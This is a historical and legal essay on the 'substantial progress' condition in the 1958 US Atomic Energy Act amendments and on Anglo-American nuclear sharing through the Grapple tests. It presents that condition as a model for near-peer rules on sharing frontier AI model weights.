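# The "Substantial Progress" Condition in the 1958 Atomic Energy Act Amendments, and Near-Peer Rules for Sharing AI

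## Why American law barred nuclear sharing with allies before 1958

In 1958 the United States Congress allowed the government to give nuclear weapon design information to an ally if that ally had already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain met this condition at once, but France, which tested its first bombs in 1960, did not.

The condition is a near-peer rule, meaning a rule that shares a technology only with those whose own capability is already close to the sharer's. A similar rule could govern who receives the weights of a frontier model, which is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. A government or company willing to share weights with allies would have to choose which ones, and it could choose those that could nearly build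 the model themselves. How good a choice that is depends partly on what Congress was trying to do in 1958, when it loosened a twelve-year-old ban on nuclear sharing.

### The wartime partnership and the 1946 Act

Britain began its own nuclear weapons project, code-named Tube Alloys, early in the Second World War. In August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged Tube Alloys with the American Manhattan Project, and many of Britain's leading scientists went to work on the American bomb. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that military and commercial cooperation would continue after the war. Roosevelt died the following April, and the Hyde Park agreement did not bind his successors. When a British field marshal raised it in June 1945, the Americans could not find their copy. That November President Harry Truman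 and the British and Canadian prime ministers agreed on "full and effective co-operation", but in practice the Americans limited it to basic science.

Congress then settled the matter in 1946 with *An Act for the development and control of atomic energy*, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act set up two bodies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency with five members, owned the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and built its bombs. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (the Joint Committee) consisted of nine senators and nine representatives. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and every bill on atomic energy went to it, so a president who wanted to change the rules on sharing first had to win the committee's support.

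The Act also created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what the AEC decided it could safely publish. Information fell into the category because of its subject, so no official had to classify it first.

Under the Act, a court could impose death or life imprisonment for passing on such data only if a jury recommended it and the person had meant to injure the United States. Someone who meant to help a foreign country, but not to harm the United States, faced up to twenty years in prison. Accounts of the Act often leave out this distinction and say that it forbade giving such data to allies on pain of death. The Act did cover allies, because its wording was "any foreign nation", which included Britain as fully as the Soviet Union.

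The Act allowed exceptions in principle. It barred any exchange on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against destructive uses existed. A later treaty, or a later agreement approved by Congress, would also override the Act, but the Quebec and Hyde Park papers were neither.

These safeguards were never established. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a United Nations body would control atomic materials everywhere. The Soviet Union would not accept unrestricted inspection, and the plan stalled in 1947 and lapsed in 1948. Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, treats the plan's failure and the McMahon Act as the two events that ended the wartime partnership. The cabinet papers he cites also show that British ministers were ambivalent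 about the plan. They worried that backing international control would spoil their chances of "special privileges" from the Americans, while Prime Minister Clement Attlee put a sound system of control first and refused to accept an American monopoly if it failed.

### The spy cases

Fear of espionage influenced the law from the start. Early in 1946, while Congress was still debating the bill, police arrested the British physicist Alan Nunn May for spying, and his case helped to produce the ban.

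Britain restarted its own weapons programme, and in 1949 the Americans offered to make atomic bombs available to the British if they cut it back. This was nearly the reverse of the 1958 rule, since Britain would have received bombs for doing less of its own work. The British government replied that a first-class power could not depend on others for such weapons, and proposed instead to limit its programme in return for American bombs. Lewis Strauss, then a member of the AEC, and two senators on the Joint Committee opposed the bargain.

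On 2 February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos as part of the British mission and had passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. His arrest ended the proposal. In 1951 the diplomat Donald Maclean defected to Moscow. From January 1947 to August 1948 he had sat on the Combined Policy Committee, through which the two governments coordinated their atomic affairs.

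Both men's cases came after the Act, so they cannot explain why Congress passed it, but they help explain why it lasted. Both men had held posts that the partnership created, which gave opponents of sharing concrete grounds to argue that secrets given to Britain would spread further. American planners took the same view of allies in general. A policy paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs, Volume II*, rests on the assumption that leakage to the Soviet Union of atomic information given to allies "would be very high".

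### Fission, boosted and thermonuclear bombs

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952. The device was more advanced than the American bombs of 1946, but Britain was still several years behind. The gap widened on 1 November, when the United States tested the first true thermonuclear device. The Soviet Union tested a boosted bomb on 12 August 1953.

A plain fission bomb gets its energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium in a chain reaction. The core blows itself apart before most of its fuel has split, which limits the size of the explosion. A boosted bomb also contains some fusion fuel, made of heavy forms of hydrogen. The heat of fission makes part of this hydrogen fuse, which releases a burst of neutrons that split more of the uranium or plutonium. Most of the energy still comes from fission.

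A two-stage thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion in its first stage to produce intense radiation, which compresses and ignites a separate second stage containing fusion fuel. Designers can enlarge the second stage to produce explosions equal to millions of tons of TNT. A large fission or boosted bomb can reach several hundred thousand tons, so a very big explosion does not prove that a country has mastered the two-stage design. This makes the British tests of 1957 and 1958 harder to judge.

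In 1952 the Joint Committee saw little for the United States to gain from sharing with Britain. President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, disagreed. He called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation", and after the Soviet test he told Congress that it was obsolete.

### What the 1954 Act loosened

In December 1953 Eisenhower and Churchill discussed letting British aircraft carry American bombs in wartime. To adapt the aircraft, British engineers needed to know the bomb's weight, its size and how it fell, all of which was Restricted Data.

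In *Budget Bureau Reviews the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Roger Jones (1954) recommended that President Eisenhower approve a bill that had grown out of the president's call that February for more atomic cooperation with allies. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let the president open two channels for sharing atomic information with allies. Through the civil channel, the AEC could send an ally Restricted Data on subjects such as refining uranium, developing reactors, producing nuclear material and protecting health. Through the military channel, the Department of Defense could send what an ally needed to make defence plans, train people to use atomic weapons or defend against them, and judge what an enemy could do with such weapons.

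The United States could not use either channel to share information on the design or fabrication of weapons. The military channel had an exception for outward features such as size, weight, shape, yield and delivery system, which solved the problem of the aircraft. Even these details could be shared only if the AEC and the Department of Defense both judged that they would reveal nothing important about the nuclear parts.

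Congress opened the military channel only to allies making "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security". A country with no atomic programme could meet that condition. Congress did not add a test of what a country could already build until 1958.

Each transfer also needed an agreement for cooperation, a formal pact with the other country that set out the terms and included a guarantee of security. The president had to determine in writing that the agreement would promote American defence without posing an unreasonable risk to it. The agreement then had to remain before the Joint Committee for thirty days while Congress was in session.

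Britain signed two such agreements in June 1955, one civil and one military, but neither filled the central gap, which was information on making nuclear warheads. A year later, according to Hansard (1956), the official record of Parliament, a member asked whether the government would try to extend the agreements to cover this. The defence minister, Sir Walter Monckton, replied that the 1954 Act ruled out information on design and fabrication.

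### The submarine reactor dispute of 1956

The two governments then tried to get more out of the civil agreement. The UK Foreign Office's *Amendment to Agreement for Co-operation on the Civil Uses of Atomic Energy* (1956), dated 13 June, widened it. According to Hansard, ministers told the Commons that the agreement would now cover military "package power" reactors, which are small self-contained plants, and reactors to drive ships, aircraft and land vehicles. Britain most wanted the American submarine reactor, which would save it millions of pounds in research.

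The 1954 Act listed "reactor development" among the civil subjects without limiting it to civilian reactors, and a submarine reactor, though military, is not a weapon. That is probably why the Attorney General found such a transfer lawful. The Joint Committee disagreed, and on 27 July its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, wrote to Eisenhower on a unanimous vote, asking him to suspend the agreements in question. In the letter, Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1956), Anderson acknowledged that the Attorney General might have read the Act strictly and literally, but held that Congress had never intended the result. He made an exception for the package power design because it had immediate non-military uses. The main dispute was over propulsion, but there was also disagreement about whether Britain met the security standards of the 1955 agreement.

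Facing an election that November, Eisenhower withdrew the offer. The setback was temporary. According to Hansard, by July 1957 a minister was able to report detailed arrangements for sending information on submarine propulsion. But Eisenhower had backed down when a committee objected, even though he had a legal opinion in his favour, so neither government could expect to share weapon designs under a generous reading of the 1954 Act. That would require a new law, which the same committee would write.

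### Sputnik and the October 1957 talks

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Five days later, in *The President's News Conference* (1957), the first reporter to question Eisenhower said that the Russians had a satellite and claimed a successful intercontinental missile, while America had neither. The reporter asked what he was going to do about it.

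Prime Minister Harold Macmillan saw an opportunity and met Strauss, who by then chaired the AEC, on 9 October. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, he wrote to Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles the next day. He wanted the two countries to pool their resources against the Soviet challenge. Eisenhower invited him to Washington for talks from 23 to 25 October.

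Dulles told the president on 22 October that the British wanted to stress their special relationship with America, but that any American statement had to show an interest in all of America's allies, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). Those allies felt more and more dependent on nuclear weapons and remote from decisions about them. Eisenhower asked whether he could stress that America and Britain were the only countries producing atomic weapons and were meeting to see how they could help the rest. Dulles thought it best not to dwell on the "two-country monopoly". The two men agreed to announce that they would ask Congress to change the law.

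At the talks, Strauss and Sir Edwin Plowden, the head of the British Atomic Energy Authority, led a group on nuclear cooperation. But according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 24 October, Eisenhower told Macmillan he thought about four applications were too secret for the two countries to pool until the Americans were satisfied that the Soviets already knew of them.

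The next day, in The American Presidency Project's *Declaration of Common Purpose* (1957), Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act so that scientists and engineers from Britain, the United States "and other friendly countries" could work closely together. In the next paragraph, the two leaders called for an end to the "indiscriminate spreading of the capacity to produce" nuclear weapons. They did not explain how a law could allow this cooperation with every friendly country without contributing to that spread. They left that question to Congress, where the administration expected "a stiff battle", according to a *New York Times* report carried on 30 October by a New Zealand newspaper archived in Papers Past.

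## What the 1958 amendments allowed and how Congress defined "substantial progress"

### From the January draft to the July law

The administration sent its draft bill to Congress on 27 January 1958, and a subcommittee of the Joint Committee held hearings. The first witness in US Congress' *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958) was Hyman Rickover, the admiral who ran the navy's reactor programme. The committee had stopped Eisenhower from giving Britain the submarine reactor in 1956, so a new law on sharing had to settle that dispute as well as the question of bombs.

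The committee then wrote its own bill, which went to the Senate as S. 3912 and to the House as H.R. 12716. In its reports to the two houses, it recommended that this "original committee bill" pass "without amendment". That phrase referred to the committee's own text, not to the administration's bill.

Macmillan returned to Washington in June, after the committee had approved the bill but before Congress passed it. According to the State Department's memorandum of the talks, Dulles called the committee's amendments "satisfactory though not quite what we had wanted". The memorandum does not record what he would have preferred, but he probably had in mind two limits on the president, the substantial progress condition and a new power for Congress to reject an agreement. Dulles added that time was short, so British and American experts should start talking before the bill became law. Macmillan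 said it was a relief, after their frustrations elsewhere, to turn to a field where they were making progress.

The main worry about the bill was that it would help more countries get the bomb. The previous October, Eisenhower had promised cooperation with Britain "and other friendly countries", which could have included many countries. On 23 June the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warned that the stalemate between the nuclear powers would become more precarious as more nations acquired atomic weapons. It put Britain in a special category and thought sharing with the British alone was a reasonable aim. Britain already had the bomb, so helping it would not add to the number of nuclear powers.

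Senator Anderson, who had chaired the committee during the 1956 dispute, shared these misgivings. He put the scientists' statement into the Congressional Record on the day he introduced his own amendments, which Congress later accepted. In its account of the bill, FAS identified "substantial progress" as the key phrase. It also reported that the Senate debate had partly clarified the phrase's purpose and that senators had only Great Britain in mind.

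The hearings had already touched on which other countries might qualify. U.S. State Department officials recalled in the July 1959 *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* that attitudes in Congress to treating France like Britain had become "very clear" at the time of the hearings.

Congress wrote a condition that any ally might one day meet, rather than settling the argument by naming Britain in the law. This suited the administration, which did not want to dwell on a "two-country monopoly", as Dulles had told Eisenhower in October. The wording also meant that another ally could build a bomb and then ask whether it qualified.

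The House passed the bill on a roll call. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, summarises it as a bill to let information and material go to allies under agreements "subject to congressional veto". Eisenhower signed the bill into law on 2 July 1958 as Public Law 85-479.

### Information on weapons and military reactors

The 1958 amendments that Eisenhower signed, reprinted in *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell, 1976), added two provisions to the 1954 Act. Section 144c covers information, and section 91c covers physical things such as parts, nuclear material and reactors.

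Section 144c(1), the law's central provision, lets the president authorise the AEC, with help from the Department of Defense, to exchange Restricted Data "concerning atomic weapons" with another nation. The information must be necessary to improve that nation's "atomic weapon design, development, or fabrication capability", and the nation must already have "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".

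Once a country meets both conditions, the clause does not exclude any weapon secret from the exchange. It specifically covers design and fabrication, which the 1954 Act had completely barred from sharing. It also does not distinguish between fission bombs and hydrogen bombs, so on the wording alone, a country could qualify with fission bombs and then receive the design of a hydrogen bomb.

Congress seems to have expected countries that received weapon data to share some in return. Section 144c(1) allows the AEC to "exchange" weapon data, while section 144c(2) allows it to "communicate or exchange" reactor data. A country could therefore receive reactor data without giving any back, but the wording on weapons suggests a trade, and only a country with its own weapons programme would have much to offer.

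Section 144c(2) covers the research, development and design of military reactors. It does not require substantial progress, so an ally with no weapons programme could receive the design of a submarine reactor.

Congress made a matching change to section 144a, the civil channel, replacing "reactor development" in the 1954 text with "civilian reactor development". The committee thus closed the gap that the Attorney General had found in 1956, while openly giving the president what he had tried to get through it. In exchange, military reactors now came under the stricter procedure for military agreements.

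### Parts, materials and reactors

Section 91c lets the president authorise the AEC or the Department of Defense, each with the other's help, to sell, lease or lend four kinds of items to another nation. It overrides the parts of the Act that would otherwise restrict transfers of nuclear material.

Clause (1) treats the non-nuclear parts of a weapon differently from those of a weapons system. In the Act, "atomic weapon" means the explosive device itself. A missile or aircraft that carries the device and can be separated from it is part of the wider system.

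An ally can receive the non-nuclear parts of a weapon only if it has made substantial progress. These parts contain no uranium or plutonium, but they can reveal a lot about the weapon's design. In an implosion bomb, ordinary high explosives surround the nuclear core and squeeze it until a chain reaction can run. The shape and timing of those explosives are among the hardest things for a new designer to get right, and someone who has the parts can measure both.

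An ally that has made no progress can still receive other non-nuclear parts of a weapons system, provided the transfer "will not contribute significantly" to its ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons. Equipment for carrying an American bomb on an allied aircraft could pass this test. The clause ends with a purpose, improving the ally's training and readiness. The punctuation leaves it unclear whether this purpose applies to both kinds of parts or only to the second.

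Clause (2) covers military reactors, and clause (3) covers the nuclear material needed to develop and run them. Neither requires substantial progress, even though highly enriched uranium can fuel a submarine and can also make a bomb. For other transfers of nuclear material, the Act requires the recipient to guarantee that it will not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose, but it exempts agreements under 91c because their purpose is military. An ally that had never built a weapon could therefore receive fuel usable in one, and any ban on diverting it had to come from the agreement itself. The United States later agreed to supply France with highly enriched uranium for a land-based prototype submarine reactor.

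Clause (4) covers nuclear material for weapons, including plutonium, enriched uranium, natural uranium, and the radioactive materials that reactors produce. As with weapon information, the transfer must be necessary to improve the recipient's weapon capability, and the recipient must have made substantial progress.

The amendments did not allow the transfer of complete weapons or finished nuclear components. Section 92, as amended, makes it unlawful to transfer an atomic weapon except as section 91 allows. A qualifying ally could get the design, the non-nuclear parts and the plutonium, but it had to make the nuclear core and assemble the bomb on its own.

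### The channel for training and planning

Section 144b, the military channel created in 1954, mattered more to most allies because they had no prospect of meeting the substantial progress condition. The channel already covered planning, training and assessing enemies. The 1958 amendments added a fourth purpose, "the development of compatible delivery systems for atomic weapons", so that allies could build or adapt aircraft and missiles to carry American warheads.

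Congress also removed the 1954 safeguard that limited shared design information to a weapon's outward features. The 1958 version relies instead on the four purposes and on the president's judgment of the risk. An ally with no weapons programme could therefore receive some information about how a weapon works if it needed that information for training or for a delivery system. The substantial progress condition applies only to exchanges meant to make the recipient better at building weapons.

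Section 144b also lets the Department of Defense send information to a regional defence organisation such as NATO. Sections 91c and 144c allow transfers only to "another nation", so NATO as a body could not receive weapon designs, no matter how capable its members were.

| Kind of transfer | Provision | Substantial progress required? | Particular test for this transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon design and fabrication information | 144c(1) | Yes | Necessary to improve the recipient's weapon capability |
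| Non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons | 91c(1) | Yes | Apparently for training and readiness |
| Other non-nuclear parts of weapons systems | 91c(1) | No | Must not contribute significantly to weapon capability |
| Nuclear material for weapons | 91c(4) | Yes | Necessary to improve the recipient's weapon capability |
| Military reactors and the material to fuel them | 91c(2) and (3) | No | None |
| Information on military reactors | 144c(2) | No | None |
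| Information for planning, training, assessing enemies and compatible delivery systems | 144b | No | Necessary for one of the four purposes |

Several allies without nuclear weapons soon made agreements under the provisions that do not require substantial progress. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard in 1961 that the United States had made such agreements with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey and Greece in 1959 and with Italy early in 1961. France also began talks on a training agreement in April 1960. According to the State Department, the aim was to give French NATO forces the data and classified equipment they needed to train with nuclear weapons and be ready to use them.

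### The conditions that came with it

Substantial progress did not entitle a country to anything. Each transfer also had to meet other conditions, which do not all favor the same outcome.

The amendments set a level of capability that a country must reach before it may receive weapon information or material. For a country below this threshold, uplift, meaning how much a transfer improves what the recipient could do without it, is a reason to refuse. Such a country may receive parts of a weapons system only if they will not significantly improve its ability to make weapons. Once a country is above the threshold, uplift becomes a requirement, and it may receive weapon information or material only if the transfer is necessary to improve that ability.

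The necessity condition is also in tension with the substantial progress condition, because the more a country can do for itself, the harder it is to argue that it needs help. A workable reading of necessity is that the information must fill a real gap in what the recipient can do at present. Congress cannot have meant a much stricter reading, because a country with good laboratories and enough time could work out most of the information alone. Hardly anything would then be necessary, and section 144c(1) would have been useless. On the workable reading, the law suits a country that is well advanced but still behind the United States. A country that had fully caught up would meet the substantial progress condition but would no longer need the information.

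This requirement also gave officials a reason to withhold some information. Even though Britain qualified, the AEC had to consider what each item would do for the British programme before sharing it.

The recipient must also be taking part in an international arrangement with the United States "by substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security", a condition Congress kept from the 1954 Act. When Eisenhower (1957), in *Letter to Carl T. Durham, Chairman, Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, submitted an agreement with Australia, he described the exchange as lasting as long as Australia continued to make such contributions. The 1958 provisions likewise apply "while" the other nation is participating, so the authority to share with an ally would lapse if it left the alliance. The substantial progress condition, by contrast, is that a country "has made" such progress.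 On that wording, a country that once met the condition would not have to show again that it did.

The president must also make two separate findings, that the cooperation will promote the common defence and that it will not pose an "unreasonable risk" to it. A harmless transfer that brought no benefit would fail, and so would a useful transfer to a government heavily infiltrated by spies. The law rules out only unreasonable risk, so some risk is acceptable. Section 91c requires the president to make these findings for the cooperation as a whole and again for each proposed transfer arrangement, so approving an agreement does not approve every shipment made under it.

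Finally, the recipient must guarantee in the agreement for cooperation that it will maintain agreed security standards and that it will not let material or Restricted Data reach unauthorised persons or leave its jurisdiction, unless the agreement allows it. Without the second guarantee, a qualifying ally could pass American designs to a country that the United States had turned down.

### Who decides

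Under section 123 of the Act, the AEC, or the Department of Defense for agreements it will carry out itself, submits a proposed agreement to the president with its recommendations. The president approves the agreement, makes the determination about defence and risk, and sends both to Congress, which refers them to the Joint Committee.

The Act does not name anyone to decide whether a country has made substantial progress. The risk clause begins "whenever the President determines", but the substantial progress clause says only "provided that" the nation has made it. The requirement that the transfer be necessary also names no one. Congress wrote both as facts that must hold before the president may act. In practice, executive branch officials had to reach a view first, because they could not lawfully propose an agreement otherwise. The committee could then accept or dispute that view when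 the agreement came before it.

The agreement with Britain followed this procedure. In his *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With the United Kingdom*, Eisenhower (1958) reported that the chairman of the AEC and the Secretary of Defense had recommended the agreement to him in a joint letter, and that he had approved it in a memorandum of reply. Their letter is dated 3 July 1958, one day after the amendments became law. The early expert talks that Dulles mentioned to Macmillan help explain why the recommendation came so quickly.

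The 1954 Act required a thirty-day wait before an agreement could take effect, but gave Congress no special power to stop it. For agreements under sections 91c, 144b and 144c, the 1958 amendments doubled the wait to sixty days while Congress is in session, and allowed Congress to block an agreement during that time if both houses passed a concurrent resolution against it. The president cannot veto such a resolution because it does not go to him for signature. Days on which either house is adjourned for more than three days do not count towards the sixty.

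The amendments made one exception to the sixty-day wait, reducing it to thirty days for the Congress then sitting. That Congress was in its last months, and a sixty-day wait might have delayed the British agreement until the following year. In October 1961 Congress shortened the process again by passing a special law that let the training agreement with France take effect at once.

The full waiting period applied to other allies. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy sent Congress an agreement with Belgium twelve days after the two governments signed it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1962) records a closed hearing at which the State Department, the Department of Defense and the AEC gave evidence on it. The committee thus had two months to question the officials responsible for an agreement and, if their answers did not satisfy it, to ask both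 houses to vote the agreement down.

After an agreement took effect, the government still had to decide whether to transfer particular documents and parts, and a president could hardly make all of these decisions himself. In Executive Order 10841 of September 1959, Eisenhower let the Secretary of Defense and the AEC make the findings on defence and risk jointly, and required them to refer a case to him if they could not agree. The AEC, which had guarded weapon secrets for twelve years, could therefore in effect block individual transfers unless the president overruled it.

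### The committee's definition

The Act does not define "substantial progress", and the phrase is loose. A country that had built a reactor to make plutonium, hired good physicists and drawn up a workable design could claim to have made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons, though a country that had exploded a bomb would have a stronger claim.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy defined "substantial progress" in its report to the Senate, *Amendment to Atomic energy act of 1954, as amended* (Senate Report 1654). The definition appears to have required considerably more than theoretical knowledge of weapon design or a limited number of tests. A country had to be able to make a variety of atomic weapons on its own, and it had to have the laboratories, factories, test site and trained staff to do so.

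Later official statements fit this account, though they do not confirm every item in it. The U.S. State Department called the definition "strict" in a July 1959 telegram and noted that the committee had just reaffirmed it. The clearest evidence on tests is the U.S. State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960), which reports that John McCone, then chairman of the AEC, told French officials that the statute and the committee's report ruled France out. France had already exploded two bombs, so a small number of tests was not enough. The despatch does not show how much weight each of the other requirements carried.

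Courts may use a committee report to work out what Congress meant, but the report is not law. An administration that wanted to help another ally could therefore have argued that the ordinary meaning of "substantial progress" was wider than the committee's definition.

That was unlikely, because Eisenhower had given way in 1956 when the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy objected to a literal reading of the 1954 Act. In 1958 the committee put its intention on record at the start, and any agreement would have to come back to it for review. McCone told the French that the interpretation of the law was "spelled out in the Joint Committee's report", which suggests that the AEC did not feel free to choose its own reading.

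Because the committee defined the phrase in a report, it could also change its interpretation later without both houses passing a new law. This made the condition easier to adjust than the text of the Act suggests, but an ally could not tell from the Act alone whether it met the condition.

The definition measures a country against a fixed standard rather than against the United States. An ally with working laboratories, factories and several types of fission bomb would meet it, even if American designers were ten years ahead. The condition is a near-peer rule in that it excluded countries far behind the most advanced ones, but it didn't require anyone to measure how far behind a qualifying country was. If American weapons improved while the standard stayed the same, the gap between the United States and a country that had just qualified would grow, and so would the uplift from sharing.

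### Four invented cases

An ally that has carried out one successful test does not meet the committee's definition of substantial progress. It has a fair case under the ordinary meaning of the words, since exploding a bomb is the step that separates a weapons programme from a research programme. But one test does not show that the country can make weapons regularly or improve on the first one. The device may have been too heavy for any aircraft to carry, and it may have used up all the country's plutonium.

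Suppose an ally has made fifty copies of a single reliable bomb. It has factories, trained staff and a real nuclear force, and it would be a far more dangerous enemy than the ally with one test. Yet it would fail the condition if the committee meant "variety" literally. That reading makes some sense, because a factory can keep producing from one set of drawings after the people who made them have left, while a country that produces several types must have designers who understand why each one works. But "variety" is vague. Officials would have to judge, for example, whether putting the same nuclear core into both a bomb and a missile warhead counts.

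A country that stole its first design is a harder case, because the definition in substance requires an ability to make weapons "on its own". It is more sensible to judge this by what the country can do now than by how it got its first design. The requirement cannot exclude every country that learned from someone else, since Congress wrote the rule with Britain in mind, and British scientists had taken home what they learned at Los Alamos during the war. If the country can only copy the stolen bomb, it fails for the same reason as the country with fifty copies. If it has since built laboratories and developed several new types, it meets the definition despite the theft. The theft would matter more to the president's judgment of the risk, because a government that steals secrets from an ally is a poor candidate to be trusted with more.

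The last country has excellent laboratories, a factory and several designs that its scientists expect to work, but it has never tested a bomb. The Act and the committee's report differ most in this case. The Act refers to progress in "development" and does not mention testing, so a lawyer could argue that the country qualifies. The report's definition, however, requires a test site, which would rule the country out. There was a practical reason for this requirement in 1958, because designers could not yet rely on computers to predict how a new bomb would behave, and an untested design was partly a guess. The United States could also detect a foreign explosion and study its debris, whereas to judge an untested design it would have had to see the design itself. A cautious ally would have been reluctant to show it before knowing whether it would get anything in return.

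## How Britain met the test and what the two countries then exchanged

Britain qualified the day after the 1958 amendments became law. It had been supplying its air force with fission bombs since 1953 and testing hydrogen bombs in the Pacific since May 1957. The Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston designed both types. Its director, William Penney, had worked on the American bomb during the war, and his deputy, William Cook, ran the hydrogen bomb programme, which the cabinet had approved in July 1954.

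### The Grapple tests

When the programme began, nobody at Aldermaston knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. The scientists learned largely by trial in Operation Grapple, a series of nine explosions at Malden Island and Christmas Island. In the table, a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the force of a million tons.

| Date | Test | Device | Type | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
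| 15 May 1957 | Grapple 1 | Short Granite | Two-stage thermonuclear, disappointing | 300 kilotons |
| 31 May 1957 | Grapple 2 | Orange Herald | Large fission bomb, boosting probably ineffective | 720–800 kilotons |
| 19 June 1957 | Grapple 3 | Purple Granite | Two-stage thermonuclear, disappointing | About 200 kilotons |
| 8 November 1957 | Grapple X | Round A | Two-stage thermonuclear | 1.8 megatons |
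| 28 April 1958 | Grapple Y | Dickens | Two-stage thermonuclear | About 3 megatons |
| 22 August 1958 | Grapple Z | Pendant | Fission, boosted with solid fusion fuel | 24 kilotons |
| 2 September 1958 | Grapple Z | Flagpole | Two-stage thermonuclear | 1.2 megatons |
| 11 September 1958 | Grapple Z | Halliard | Three-stage thermonuclear | 800 kilotons |
| 23 September 1958 | Grapple Z | Burgee | Fission, boosted with tritium gas | 25 kilotons |

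Short Granite followed the two-stage plan, but its yield was far below what its designers wanted. For Purple Granite they added uranium-235 to the second stage and changed its outer layer to aluminium, but the yield was even lower. "We haven't got it right", Cook told the task force commander. The two tests showed that Britain had the right general idea but could not yet make it work.

Orange Herald, which Britain fired between the two Granites, was a more conservative design: a very large boosted fission bomb. No single-stage device has produced a bigger explosion. But John Corner, who led Aldermaston's theoretical physicists, had estimated about the same yield without boosting, so the fusion fuel probably added little or nothing. The test showed that Britain could build a bomb of nearly a megaton if it was willing to use about 120 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

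Some ministers thought that was almost enough. The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, asked Cook why the government should pay for more tests when Orange Herald met most military needs. Cook answered that such bombs wasted expensive uranium, could not yield more than about a megaton, and were too big for missiles or for any aircraft smaller than the air force's heaviest bombers. Sandys was not convinced, but he let the tests continue.

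Aldermaston then simplified the second stage, which in Short Granite had fourteen layers of heavy and light materials. Where a light material pushes against a heavy one, small ripples at the boundary grow until the two mix, and the mixing spoils the compression. Round A had only three layers, and a more powerful first stage to squeeze them harder. It worked, and it was Britain's first real hydrogen bomb. But the designers had expected one megaton and got nearly two, so they did not yet fully understand it. The blast damaged buildings, fuel tanks and helicopters on Christmas Island.

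For Grapple Y, British designers used more fusion fuel and less uranium-235. Keith Roberts, an Aldermaston physicist, calculated beforehand that the device could reach three megatons, and it did. Because the calculation was correct, the test was better evidence of the designers' mastery than a large explosion alone, and better evidence than Grapple X had been.

Aldermaston used the Grapple Z tests to turn these devices into practical weapons. Roberts and a colleague, Bryan Taylor, had found that the radiation from one nuclear explosion could spoil another bomb nearby, so an enemy might disable British warheads by setting off its own among them. In Pendant and Burgee, Aldermaston tried two ways of boosting a small fission bomb to make a lighter first stage. Flagpole was a smaller version of the Grapple Y device. Halliard had two fission stages in front of the thermonuclear one, a layout its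 designers thought would resist radiation without boosting. By late September Aldermaston had demonstrated everything it needed for a megaton bomb that weighed no more than a ton and could survive a nearby nuclear explosion.

### The tests and the timetable of the law

When Eisenhower promised on 25 October 1957 to ask Congress for a new law, Britain had no working hydrogen bomb. Its best result was Orange Herald, and its two attempts at a two-stage weapon had failed. Eisenhower therefore acted more because of Sputnik and the state of the alliance than because of anything Aldermaston had achieved.

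Grapple X came two weeks later, eleven weeks before the administration sent its draft bill to Congress. Grapple Y followed while the Joint Committee was still working on the bill, seven weeks before the House passed it on 19 June 1958. The committee was well placed to find out what had happened, because two senior American officers, an admiral and a general, had watched Grapple X, and the AEC had a legal duty to keep the committee informed. Congress knew that Britain already met the condition when it limited weapon information to countries that had made substantial progress.

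Congress chose the condition's wording to fit Britain, so Britain's success is a poor guide to how hard the condition was to meet. The four Grapple Z tests could not have helped Britain meet it, since they all came after the agreement with Britain had taken effect. They could still influence how much the Americans shared under the agreement, which the British knew would depend partly on what they had to offer.

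### The finding of 3 July 1958

The formal finding is one sentence in Eisenhower's (1958) *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom*, addressed to the Secretary of Defense and the acting chairman of the AEC. Eisenhower wrote that he noted from their joint recommendation that Britain had made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. He kept the stronger word "determine" for his finding that the agreement would promote American defence without unreasonable risk, which follows the wording of the Act. He did not mention any test or type of bomb, but he had a classified supplement from the same two officials that may have gone into detail.

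Dulles and Lord Hood, the British minister in Washington, signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the same day. The text, in the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), opens with the reasons for the agreement, including that "both countries have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". US progress was not in doubt, but the wording made the agreement a bargain between two nuclear powers, and most of its terms apply to both. Each country may give the other weapon information if it judges, after consultation, that the recipient needs it to improve its ability to design, develop and make weapons. Congress had left open who judges that need, and the agreement gives the decision to the country that owns the information.

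The agreement took effect on 4 August, once the shortened thirty-day wait in Congress was over.

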